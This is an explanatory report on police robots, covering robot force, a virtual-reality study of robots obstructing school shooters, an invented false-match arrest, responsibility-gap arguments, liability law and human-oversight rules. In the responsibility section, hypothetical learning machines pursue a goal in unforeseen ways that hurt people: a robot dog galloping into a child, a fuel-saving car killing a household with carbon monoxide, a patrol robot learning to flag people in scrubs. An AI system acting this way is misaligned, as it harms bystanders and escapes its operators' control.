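Supporters of robot force point out that a robot doesn't need to defend itself. An officer who thinks a man is reaching for a gun may have less than a second to decide, and if she waits and is wrong, she may die, whereas a robot would only be damaged. *Policing Police Robots* suggests that robots could make detentions and arrests safer for suspects as well as for officers. Isaacs and colleagues add that a robot can go close enough to use a Taser on an armed person, while an officer keeping a safe distance might only be able to use a gun.

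The law would support this patience. Isaacs and colleagues point out that officers may be justified in shooting someone who fires at them, but that firing at a robot hardly justifies force in return. If police adopted that rule, they would lose one common reason for shooting people whenever a robot went in first.

But nearly all of these benefits come from the officer's distance, which a remote-controlled robot also provides. The deputies in Sacramento County took the knife without risking a stabbing, and a person flew the drone throughout. To justify a robot that decides for itself, supporters would need cases where a remote operator is too slow or loses the signal, and where a wrong decision by the robot would do less harm than the delay.

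The argument that a robot can wait because it does not need to protect itself is weakest in the emergencies where people most want it to act quickly, since those mostly involve danger to someone else. If a man seems about to shoot a hostage, the hostage may die while the robot waits, and having no need to protect itself does not help the robot judge whether he is bluffing.

Robots could also make police more willing to use force. Isaacs and colleagues describe a worry that operators will find it easier to hurt a figure on a screen than a person in front of them, though they add that several people in a calmer room might make better decisions. Reason (2020) compares armed robots to SWAT teams, which American police created for sieges and riots, although fewer than one in ten SWAT raids now involve such situations.

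A robot that makes each confrontation safer can still increase the total harm if police use it in more confrontations. Suppose police shoot someone in four of 100 armed stand-offs a year, or 4 percent. If robots halve that rate to 2 percent, but police send them to 300 stand-offs because this seems safe, there will be six shootings. The Policing Project wants a moratorium on all robot force, including less-lethal weapons, while researchers study effects like these.

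### A robot against a school shooter

In late 2024, researchers at Pennsylvania State University tested a milder intervention, in which a robot with no gun or Taser tries to obstruct a shooter. McClurg (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, envisages using robots that a school already has for jobs such as cleaning. An alarm or the emergency services would activate the robots, which would then find and approach the shooter on their own.

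The 150 participants came from a university and had an average age of 23.5. All were men, because nearly all school shooters are male. Each wore a headset and spent five minutes in a virtual copy of Columbine High School, trying to shoot as many simulated students and staff as possible. Each floor had one robot. An "aggressive" robot raced to where its software predicted the shooter would be in five seconds, while a "passive" one followed five metres behind the shooter. Some robots distracted the shooter only by their presence, some added flashing lights and a siren, and some also released a puff of smoke every second.

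| Condition (30 participants each) | Average victims | Change from no robot |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | 35.2 | – |
| Aggressive, presence only | 32.1 | −9% |
| Aggressive, lights and siren | 29.2 | −17% |
| Passive, lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 | −30% |
| Aggressive, lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 | −47% |

The 47 percent fall remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Smoke seems to account for most of it. Adding smoke to an aggressive robot cut the number of victims by 36 percent, whereas adding lights and a siren made no significant difference. With smoke, aggressive robots did better than passive ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. No group faced smoke without a robot, so we can't tell whether smoke machines on the ceiling would have worked as well.

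The comparison with no robot has another weakness. The paper describes the no-robot group in one place as part of the study and in another as coming from an earlier study. If those 30 men took part earlier, participants were not randomly assigned to face a robot or not, and some other difference between the groups may have affected the result.

The virtual robots also worked better than real ones would. They had no faulty sensors or delays, always received the shooter's location from security cameras, and could move 30 percent faster than he walked. The simulated victims followed a script, and the smoke didn't choke anyone. In a real corridor, smoke might stop children from finding the exit or police from finding the gunman. A shooter who had read about the robots could ignore or destroy them. McClurg acknowledges most of these limits and cites earlier work in which volunteers in virtual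 reality fired and hit people at rates similar to those of real school shooters.

Even a perfect robot would sometimes respond to false alarms. The paper cites a database that counted 1,244 American school shootings from 2021 to 2024, or about 311 a year. The country has roughly 130,000 schools, so an average school would have one about every 400 years. If a school's system went off by mistake once every ten years, there would be about 40 false activations for each real shooting. In each one, the robot would chase somebody through a school and fill the corridor with smoke. A person watching the cameras could prevent most of that by confirming there was a gunman before the robot moved. But this check would take time, and in the simulation without a robot, the shooter hit someone every eight and a half seconds.

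## Who is responsible when a police robot acts and nobody told it to?

The people who chose to use the robot, set its trigger or acted on its alert are usually responsible for the result, even though none of them ordered the particular act. Getting compensation from them is harder, and in the United States it can depend on whether the injured person can prove that the mistake resulted from police policy.

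### An invented case

The following case is invented. A city's police department rents a patrol robot that circles a hospital car park at night and compares faces with a list of burglary suspects. At 1.40 a.m. it matches Martin Hale, a nurse walking to his car after a late shift, to a man on the list. The alert goes to a remote supervisor, who works for the vendor and is watching 12 robots. Six seconds later she forwards it to the police without opening the two photographs.

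An officer arrives. Hale offers her his hospital badge and driving licence, which show a different name from the one in the alert. She tells him the system has matched him, pulls his arm behind his back and breaks his wrist, although he isn't resisting. Police hold him for five hours, until his fingerprints show that he isn't the person named in the alert.

Some of the causes of Hale's arrest date back months. The police chief had accepted the vendor's suggested matching threshold and told officers in writing to detain anyone the robot matched. In the six months before the arrest, officers had acted on 40 matches, of which 36 were wrong. The city council had approved the contract without asking for an error rate. The vendor had bought its face-matching software from a smaller developer, which had warned in its technical notes that most of the testing used daylight photographs.

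### What each of them controlled

The officer controlled how much force she used. She couldn't know how the software compared faces, but she could read a driving licence, and anyone can foresee that wrenching a man's arm may injure him. She is responsible for the injury to Hale's wrist, whoever caused the alert. She shares responsibility for the detention with the chief, who had told her to detain people in Hale's position.

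The remote supervisor could have stopped the alert by looking at the photographs, and she knew that forwarding it would send police to a stranger at night. But her employer had also assigned her 11 other robots to watch, so the company is partly responsible for her mistake.

The chief had never heard of Hale, but he could have looked up the 36 wrong matches. At that rate, his officers would wrongly detain 72 people a year. If one detention in 50 causes an injury, the department should expect to hurt an innocent person about every eight months. The chief couldn't have predicted who would be hurt or when, but he could have prevented most of the harm by changing one sentence of his instruction.

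The city controlled the money, so council members could have made the contract depend on test results from the car park at night. They didn't need technical training to ask how often the machine was wrong.

The vendor was in the best position to foresee this fault, because it knew both that the robot would work in the dark and that the developer had tested the software in daylight. It also chose the word "match" for the alert to the officer, when "possible match" would have been more honest. The developer controlled the training and testing but not where the vendor used the software. The developer's warning is a partial defence, and a better one if it was placed where the vendor would read it.

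Hale's case has no shortage of people to blame. Philosophers worry more about cases in which everyone has a good excuse.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the way we ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, the operator answers for what happens, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer does. A man who burns down his house with a candle has himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, he can blame its maker. Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement. His argument has four premises:

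1. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control a particular act.
3. Human supervision often can't make up for this, because the machine is too fast, knows more than the supervisor or would cost too much to watch.
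4. Society can't do without such machines.

If all four are true, machines will keep causing harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. One of Matthias's examples is an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that learns to gallop because galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a child. The manufacturer didn't program it to gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy.

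Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about war in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who should stand trial. The programmers may have warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and if it learns, they couldn't control what it chose. The commanding officer sent it out but didn't pick the target. Sparrow thinks punishing the machine would be pointless, because punishment has to make its object suffer. He concludes that using such a weapon is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too immature to take the blame.

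The requirement that someone be responsible is at least as strong in policing, since the police owe an explanation to residents they detain by mistake. But Sparrow's argument covers fewer machines than his paper's title suggests. He accepts that a weapon that is autonomous only in that it sometimes hits the wrong target is like long-range artillery, and that whoever orders its use remains responsible. A K5 is much more like artillery than like a soldier with his own aims.

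Sparrow also describes a situation closer to Hale's. A fighter pilot sees icons on a screen that mark other aircraft as friend or enemy, and has seconds to act on them. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the software is wrong. Perhaps we can't if the pilot had no other way to tell, but Hale's officer had a driving licence in front of her to check against.

### Can the people who deployed it refuse the blame?

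One reply to Sparrow is that somebody can agree to take responsibility in advance. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do, including acts she couldn't have controlled. Her agreement answers Sparrow's objection that blaming a commander would be unfair. A police chief could make the same agreement before a robot's first patrol, but it would mean little if she faced no serious consequences after a disaster.

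In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke proposes sharing responsibility through the military chain of command. A police department has ranks too, so this works for the officer and the chief. It works less well for the remote supervisor or the software developer, whom the chief can't command, promote or demote. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and rejects the claim that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle.

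Organisations can also be answerable when no individual is. Suppose a records clerk had counted the false matches, a purchasing officer had read the warning about daylight and a trainer had drafted the instruction to detain. Each knew one fact that looked harmless, and only the department as a whole knew enough to see the danger. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that it arose in companies and bureaucracies long before AI.

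A city can apologise to Hale, pay him and withdraw the instruction without first finding a culprit. This meets most of his needs. It does less to deter future mistakes, because the money comes from taxpayers and the people who made the mistakes may never notice the loss.

### Which premise fails?

The answer is different for scheduled, triggered and unspecified acts. Suppose first that the act was scheduled, and the robot rolled into Hale on its usual round without having made a match. The premise that nobody could predict the act is then false, because the department chose the route and hours, the vendor programmed how the robot avoids people, and both knew it would meet tired pedestrians in the dark. The collision might still be nobody's fault, just as a collision with a street sweeper might be.

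A false match is a triggered act. Nobody could have predicted that the software would pick out Hale, so Matthias is right about that, but he is wrong that responsibility requires predicting the particular act. He considers this objection in a footnote, where he says that knowing 97 percent of lifts run close to their best doesn't rule out errors, and so doesn't help us decide who is responsible. But we often hold people responsible for statistical risks. A bus company that skips its brake checks can't predict which bus will crash, and no one would accept that as an excuse. The chief's record of 36 wrong matches in 40 is the same kind of knowledge.

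Matthias's argument is strongest for acts that nobody specified. Suppose the robot keeps learning after delivery from how officers respond to its alerts. It begins to flag people in hospital scrubs because officers responded quickly the first few times. No one wrote a rule about scrubs, and no test before delivery could have revealed this behavior. The robotics lawyer Ryan Calo gave another example in A&E's *Robot Cops Are Coming Soon. How Much Power Will They Have?* (2018). A hybrid car designed to experiment with ways to save fuel learns that it uses less when it starts the day with a full battery. It runs its engine in the garage overnight and kills the household with carbon monoxide. The manufacturer could plausibly say that it had never foreseen that kind of harm.

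A city doesn't need a patrol robot that revises its own grounds for suspicion overnight, so Matthias's premise that we can't do without the machine fails here. He defends it with examples such as planetary exploration and medical diagnosis where no pathologist is available. The police can freeze the software between tested updates or leave the robot in its charging bay. If they do neither, they have chosen to expose the public to an unknown risk and can be held responsible for that choice.

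This leaves a small gap. People might test a robot thoroughly, restrict what it does and watch it closely, and it might still hurt someone in a way none of them had imagined. None of them would deserve blame. Matthias himself notes that society already shares the cost of some accidents that are nobody's fault through taxes and insurance, and the city could compensate anyone its robot injures in the same way.

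### Four gaps, and the person standing nearest

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe four responsibility gaps. One is the culpability gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed, and this is the gap Matthias and Sparrow had in mind. There is hardly any culpability gap in Hale's case.

It does have a gap in what they call moral accountability, meaning people's ability to explain their actions to each other. When Hale asks the officer why she is arresting him, she can only say that the system matched him. The developer's engineers might not be able to say much more. Freezing the robot's software would not help, because this can happen even with software that stopped learning before it left the factory.

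Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain their actions to a public forum. It weakens when decisions move to contractors, whose work is harder to examine. The council can summon the chief to a meeting, but it may be unable to make the developer explain how the matching works unless the contract requires it.

The last gap is in active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. This gap appears when an engineer puts a warning about daylight in the technical notes but never asks whether the robot will work at night, or when a supervisor thinks of her job as clearing a queue.

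Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the gaps to criticise "legal solutionism", the belief that better liability rules would be enough to close them. If the vendor's insurer paid Hale next week, he would still have no explanation, and the chief's instruction would still be in force.

People can also blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this problem after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored trouble with the filters for weeks. After Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, American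 news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion. But the speed sensors had iced up, and Airbus already knew of the problem and had begun to replace them.

Elish's example closest to policing is the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's automatic braking was off. Attention turned to the safety driver after news sites showed video of her glancing down at her lap. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

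Hale's officer would probably get the same treatment, because her body camera recorded her breaking a nurse's wrist and no camera recorded the chief accepting a threshold. But she would deserve much of it. Elish describes people who had little control, and the officer fully controlled how hard she pulled. The remote supervisor fits the description better. Her company could call her the accountable human in the loop, although it had arranged her work so that she had almost no time to act as one.

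Elish also gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample. In the 1980s, this radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish thinks this was partly because the operators had no sign of a fault, and partly because investigators had spent months on the accidents before the public heard of them.

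Police discipline wouldn't get Hale any money, and it tends to follow the crumple-zone pattern. The department can retrain, suspend or dismiss the officer, and it only has to prove that she broke its rules, not that she violated the Constitution. Because she made the detention on the chief's instruction, the department could more easily discipline her for the force than for the detention. It can't discipline the remote supervisor, though it could ask the vendor to take her off the contract.

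### Suing the officer and the city

Hale's main legal option in the United States is a civil rights suit under Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue officials who violate their constitutional rights. He would make separate claims for unlawful arrest and excessive force, and the officer would claim qualified immunity against both. Qualified immunity protects an official from paying damages unless earlier law had made it clear to any reasonable officer that the conduct was unlawful.

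The officer would probably lose on the force claim, because courts have often said that officers may not use serious force on someone who isn't resisting. The arrest claim is harder for Hale to win, because judges have decided few cases about arrests based on software matches and hardly any about robots. An officer can therefore avoid paying damages for a new kind of mistake because courts have rarely ruled on it.

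This has already happened in Reno, Nevada, where in September 2023 face-recognition software at the Peppermill casino matched Jason Killinger, a delivery driver, to a man the casino had banned for sleeping there. Killinger was carrying several identity documents, but a police officer, Richard Jager, arrested him. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino* quotes body-camera video in which Jager explains that the software "says it's a 100% match". Killinger spent half a day in detention, until his fingerprints cleared him, and says he suffered bruises and shoulder pain.

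According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Jager had phoned his sergeant, who told him to make the arrest and check the fingerprints. The department had no policy on face recognition. In January 2026 Jager testified that he took full responsibility and that the arrest should never have happened.

Jager's testimony sounds like an example of a moral crumple zone, but the court moved blame away from him and toward the city. Judge Miranda Du held that Jager had qualified immunity for the arrest and, in March 2026, allowed Killinger to add the city as a defendant. Our Town Reno reports that Killinger is still suing Jager for excessive force, malicious prosecution and fabricating evidence. The casino settled separately for an undisclosed sum.

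Cities can't claim qualified immunity, but under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a city is not liable merely because it employs an officer who violated someone's rights. The victim has to show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. Poor training can count, but only if the city was deliberately indifferent to the danger, which usually means its leaders knew of similar violations and did nothing.

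The chief's written instruction would make this fairly easy for Hale, provided that the chief had the final say over police policy. If the chief had instead written that officers must never detain anyone on a match alone, the city could say that the officer broke its rules. Hale would then have to prove that officers routinely ignored the rule and that the chief knew. A city can therefore be harder to hold liable when officers ignore a good policy than when they follow a bad one, at least until someone produces records of what officers did and what the chief knew.

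Killinger is trying to prove a custom among Reno police. Jager testified that they accepted matches from reputable businesses as identification, and the lawsuit alleges thousands of unlawful arrests. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, have taken up his case. By October, the city's liability depended on how it had trained its officers (Burt, 2026, *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*).

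A similar suit is under way in Florida. Police there arrested Robert Dillon in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. They had run a grainy image of the suspect through face-recognition software, according to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026). The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) accuses police of letting the software "stand in for an investigation". It names the City of Jacksonville Beach, two officers and the sheriff of Jacksonville as defendants, but not the company that made the software.

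### Suing the company

The remote supervisor's mistake matters most in a claim against the vendor. A company is normally liable for its employees' carelessness at work, and the victim doesn't have to prove a policy or custom. If a police dispatcher had forwarded the alert without looking at the photographs, Hale would have found it much harder to bring a federal claim against the city.

The vendor would reply that the officer chose to use force and that it isn't responsible for her choice. A court would ask whether her reaction was foreseeable. If a vendor tells police at 1.40 a.m. that they are about to meet a burglar, it can foresee some use of force, but perhaps not that an officer would break the wrist of a man holding out his driving licence.

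Hale could also claim that the robot was a defective product. American product liability is mostly state law. In many states a victim can win without proving that the manufacturer was careless, although he may have to show that a safer design was available. Calo told A&E that when a robot with no operator kills someone, civil liability is "probably" a product-liability question.

That is more convincing for a collision than for a false match. Nobody injured by a police or security robot appears to have brought a reported lawsuit in the United States, though some victims may have settled quietly. But Trudy Perez, a parking attendant in Tempe, is suing over a Starship delivery robot. She says it suddenly reversed into her leg on a university campus in 2023 and knocked her down. FOX 10 Phoenix reports that she alleges negligence and strict product liability. If a patrol robot had done the same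 to Hale, he could bring the same claims.

An alert is closer to information than to a physical product, and American courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) concerned a man accused of murder three days after a New Jersey court released him before trial. The victim's mother sued over the risk-assessment tool that judges used to help decide whom to release. A federal appeals court held that the tool was not a product under New Jersey's product liability law. Hale would argue that his case is different because the matching software is part of a 400-pound machine, like its brakes. He might win with that argument, but it would be risky to rely on it.

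### The new European rules

Hale would have a clearer product claim in the European Union. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The vendor would be liable as the robot's manufacturer, and the developer as the maker of a defective component, without Hale having to show that either was careless.

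He would still have to show that the software was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. One wrong match wouldn't prove that, since all face-matching software makes some. It would be strong evidence if nine in ten matches were wrong at night in the place where the vendor had sent the robot to work.

Two provisions would greatly help him. A court can presume the defect or its link to his injury if he shows that it is likely and the technology's complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. And if the defect and the officer's roughness together caused the injury, her roughness wouldn't reduce what the companies owe him. The companies could try to recover a share from the police afterwards.

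The directive also requires courts to consider how a product's ability to learn after its sale affects its safety, so a manufacturer cannot use the fact that a machine taught itself as a defence. But the manufacturer can generally escape liability by showing that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, unless the country has removed this defence. Such cases are roughly the small gap that remains from Matthias's argument.

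The directive covers Hale's broken wrist and any medically recognised psychological harm. It doesn't cover five lost hours or the embarrassment of an arrest outside his workplace. It also doesn't cover robots that were on the market before the deadline, unless someone substantially modifies them later. A city that bought its robots in November 2026 would generally be under the 1985 directive, which didn't mention software.

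The police use the product but don't manufacture it, so Hale would sue them under national law. In Germany the state normally pays when an official wrongly harms someone in the course of duty. North Rhine-Westphalia, the state that includes Cologne, also compensates people for unlawful police measures even if nobody was at fault. If the robot could lawfully compare faces in Cologne, and the police detained Hale unlawfully because of it, he could claim compensation without showing who was to blame. A rule like this closes most of the gap in compensation without a theory of machine responsibility.

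The table gives rough prospects for Hale on the facts above.

| Claim | Broken wrist | Five hours in custody |
|---|---|---|
| US civil rights suit against the officer | Good, because he wasn't resisting | Poor, because of qualified immunity |
| US civil rights suit against the city | Uncertain, because the instruction was to detain people, not to hurt them | Good, because of the written instruction |
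| US negligence suit against the vendor | Uncertain, because the officer chose to use force | Fair, because a detention was foreseeable |
| US product claim against the vendor and developer | Uncertain, because an alert may not be a product | Poor |
| EU product claim against the vendor and developer | Good, if he shows that the software was defective | None |
| Claim against the police in North Rhine-Westphalia | Good | Good |

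Hale would have a much weaker case in the United States if the software had been right 19 times in 20, the photographs had looked alike, he had left his licence at home, and he had broken his wrist by tripping on a kerb in handcuffs. A reasonable mistake about identity generally doesn't violate the Constitution, so his claims against the officer and the city would both fail. He would probably have to pay his own medical bills, even though he was innocent and just as badly hurt.

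### The records he would need

Hale would have to show which step went wrong, and almost all of the evidence would be on other people's computers. He would need the robot's records: the alert, both photographs, the match score, the threshold, the software version and the original video. This evidence could change whom he sues. If the photograph on the list was of Hale but filed under another man's name, the software matched him correctly and the fault lies with whoever kept the list.

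The supervisor's screen log would show how long she had the alert open and whether she looked at the photographs. The radio recording would show what she or a dispatcher told the officer, and the body-camera video would show whether Hale resisted.

To win against the city, he would need older records: the outcomes of the 40 earlier matches, the chief's instruction, the training materials and any complaints. The vendor's test results and its contract with the city would show who knew about the daylight problem and who had promised to deal with it.

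American courts can order defendants to hand over such records, but usually only after the victim has described a plausible case, and proving a custom is difficult without seeing the files. Killinger's lawyers could investigate how often Reno police had based arrests on face recognition only after the judge added the city to his suit. The European directive also requires the victim to present enough facts to make the claim plausible before a court will order disclosure. But if the company then fails to hand over the evidence, the court will presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

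Hale could also use public-records laws to seek the records. In the lawsuit over Chula Vista's drone footage, a California appeals court ruled in 2023 that police couldn't treat all of the video as investigative material exempt from disclosure. Many systems record over old video, so Hale's lawyer should write to both the police and the vendor within days and tell them to preserve everything. A federal judge can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence it had a duty to keep, but that would help Hale less than having the video.

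The 2016 accident at the Palo Alto shopping centre shows that a robot's maker may hold the evidence of what the robot did. The toddler's family said that the K5 knocked him down and kept going, according to IBTimes UK's *Security robot floors toddler at US shopping mall*. Knightscope, which makes the K5, denied this, citing video from the robot's own cameras, according to KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*.

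## What rules keep a human in charge, and can they work?

Most of the rules that would keep a person in charge of police robots are proposals, internal police policies or laws that haven't fully taken effect. They can work where a person makes a few decisions a day and has enough time and evidence to say no. Nobody can properly approve every warning from a fleet that speaks to someone every few seconds, so those warnings need a different kind of check.

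Many American police departments have no rules of their own. "There are no standards. There are no policies," Matthew Guariglia of the digital rights group EFF says of most departments, in an article from NCJA, a criminal justice association.

### The Policing Project's proposal

The Policing Project's *Police Robots* is a detailed template for legislators that covers drones as well as ground robots. Its central rule, set out in the Project's *Accountability*, is that human operators should decide where a robot patrols and how it interacts with people. The system should log those commands automatically. If software suggests where to send the robot, a person has to approve. The robot may still steer around obstacles by itself.

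If a K5 robot knocks someone down in a car park, the department should be able to use the log to tell investigators who sent it there and when.

One rule would let only humans hold two-way conversations through a police robot, and they would have to begin by identifying themselves and their agency. The rule wouldn't apply to general announcements, such as hazard warnings.

Police would also have to announce where a patrol robot will work and why they chose the place, unless they document significant reasons for secrecy. The aim is to expose patterns, such as sending robots to one neighbourhood and officers to another, and to avoid scaring people away from protests or places of worship. A five-foot robot with strobe lights is already easy to see, and a department that wants to deter burglars wants them to know about it, so publishing the locations might help burglars only a little.

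After each deployment, police would disclose what the robot was for, what data it collected and how the incident ended. State attorneys general or inspectors general would carry out routine audits. Independent testers would check that robots are safe to use near people, and vendors would have to support their marketing claims with data. A company that advertised 95 percent accuracy, as SUPCON does for its traffic robots in Hangzhou, would have to show how it got that figure.

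Vendors would also need a way to disable a robot, or one of its features, if police used it unlawfully or against the terms of service. This could stop misuse faster than a lawsuit. But a company is a poor judge of whether its own customer has broken the law, and it may lose money by acting. Legislators could reduce this problem by letting a court or an inspector general order the shutdown. A hacker who gained access to the shutdown system could also turn off a robot during an emergency.

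### Which acts would the proposal forbid?

The proposal doesn't go through unprompted acts one by one, but its rules give fairly clear answers for most of those described so far.

| Unprompted act | Would the rules allow it? |
|---|---|
| A K5 makes its scheduled rounds | Yes, if a person chose the area and police announced it |
| A robot steers around a pedestrian | Yes |
| A robot plays a safety message to a whole crowd | Probably |
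| A robot tells one rider to move back behind the line | Probably not |
| A robot drives to the source of a signal | Not until a person approves the trip |
| A gunshot alert launches a drone | Not until a person approves the flight |
| A robot's chatbot gives someone directions | No |
| A robot starts following a man because his walk looks suspicious | No |

The single rider is the hardest case. A vendor could argue that the engineer who wrote the rule about stop lines decided how the robot interacts with people. The Policing Project asks only for "a reasonable degree of control" and acknowledges that courts have probably not yet defined it. But it also wants a log of operators' commands, and a rule written months earlier hardly counts as a command about a particular rider at the junction today.

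The ban on automated conversation is probably too broad. A tourist who asks which metro line to take loses little if a chatbot answers, as long as she knows it's a chatbot. The case for having a human answer is much stronger if she asks whether she is free to leave.

Other parts of the framework restrict what a robot may do even when a person has ordered it. The Policing Project wants police to get a warrant before using a drone to watch private property, except in an emergency. Gunfire would usually count as an emergency, but loud music wouldn't. Besides the moratorium on force, it would generally bar robots from blocking people's way, so a robot that rolled in front of a suspect to keep him from leaving would break the rules even if it didn't touch him.

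All of these rules are for police agencies. A private security company used the Daxbots that ordered people off a business campus in Tempe, so the framework wouldn't have covered them.

### What American law requires now

New York's police already have a written policy that forbids nearly all unprompted action by one group of robots. A city law, the POST Act, makes the department publish a policy for each surveillance technology it uses. After the city council amended the law in 2025, the department wrote a separate policy for its three "tactical" robots, including the four-legged Spot, which it calls Digidog. That policy, *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), dated 4 February, requires a trained operator to stay at the scene and "maintain continuous control throughout use". A supervisor in one of two specialist units decides whether a robot is appropriate. Police may not use these robots for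 routine patrol, surveillance, traffic enforcement or crowd control, and the robots carry no weapons or face recognition.

Staff must log the date, time, place, purpose, operator and authorising officer each time they use a robot, but the department keeps none of the robot's video or sound. This protects the privacy of people whose homes the robot enters. It also prevents auditors from seeing what the robot did. If the robot knocked someone over, investigators would have to rely on witnesses and any body-camera video.

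The policy doesn't cover patrol robots, so it wouldn't by itself prevent another trial like the one in Times Square. The department also writes the policy. The POST Act requires it to publish its rules but doesn't give the council a veto over them.

Some cities, including Oakland and Seattle, go further by requiring the council to approve a surveillance technology before police use it. These laws can be loosened. In 2024, San Francisco's voters let police start using a new technology first and bring its policy to the city's board within a year. California's law on military equipment requires a local vote and a yearly review, but the first item on its list is "unmanned, remotely piloted" vehicles. A lawyer could argue that this wording exempts robots with no pilot, the ones that most need a rule, because they aren't remotely piloted.

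State laws and bills mostly concern weapons. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015, but not less-lethal ones, and Virginia bans government agencies from using armed drones with few exceptions. Proposals for ground robots vary widely. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) supported a New York City bill that would ban armed police robots and uses "substantially likely" to kill. A New York state bill that Governing describes would also ban unarmed robots that "may potentially cause injury". That wording could ban nearly every police robot, because a 420-pound K5 or a drone in flight may injure someone whenever it moves.

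None of these weapons rules directly addresses whether a person or the robot makes the decision. A department could comply with all but the broadest of them and still let unarmed robots patrol, issue orders and take off on their own.

### Europe's two sets of rules

Article 11 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016) requires EU member states to prohibit police decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have an adverse legal effect on someone or otherwise significantly affect them. A state can make exceptions by law, but it must provide safeguards that include the right to have a person intervene.

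A robot that fined a rider would fall under this ban unless national law allowed it. A spoken reminder to put on a helmet probably wouldn't, since it changes nobody's legal position. An alert that an officer acts on is harder to classify. If she looks at the video and decides for herself, the decision isn't solely automated, but she may simply follow the alert. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies on it heavily. That case concerned a different law, but the wording is similar, so a court might apply the same reasoning to police alerts.

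The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the Act's text, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires whoever uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A country can waive this rule for police if it considers the check disproportionate.

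These duties don't apply yet. Legislators amended the Act in July 2026 to move the start date for police systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025. They limit live face recognition by police in public places to a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or a suspect in certain serious crimes, which don't include ordinary burglary.

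Many police robots may never come under the oversight duties. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* gives examples of systems that fall outside the high-risk list for policing, including software that detects missing helmets, red-light violations, gunshots, weapons and number plates. Software that detects "unusual behaviour or movements" is also outside the list, because it doesn't identify the person. This exclusion is strange, because alerts about odd behaviour are the weakest grounds for a stop, and someone wrongly detained is no better off because the software didn't identify them.

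Automatic drone launches may be treated more strictly. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that decides when or where to send emergency services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that automatically sends crews to a wildfire. By the same reasoning, software that launches a police drone at the sound of gunfire would probably count, even though a gunshot detector alone doesn't. Under the draft, linked AI components count as one system if they serve a listed purpose together, and adding a human approver isn't enough to take a system off the list. The guidelines aren't binding, and the final version is expected by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

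### What Chinese law leaves to officers

China's general laws on enforcement already limit what a traffic robot can do. Under the Administrative Compulsion Law, only qualified officials may use coercive measures, such as seizing a vehicle, and an agency can't delegate that power. The Administrative Penalty Law, as revised in 2021, lets agencies collect evidence with electronic equipment, but they must publish the equipment's location and review each record before using it as evidence to punish anyone.

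A formal warning is a penalty under that law, so the Hangzhou robot's "reminders" have to stay informal, whatever the company's publicity calls them. The law's requirement to publish locations resembles the Policing Project's, but the law's drafters presumably had fixed cameras in mind. It's unclear how precisely a notice must give the location of a robot that moves.

### How many people would it take to approve every warning?

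If Hangzhou's 15 robots had needed permission for each warning they gave in their first three days, the police centre would have received 524 requests an hour, or about one every seven seconds.

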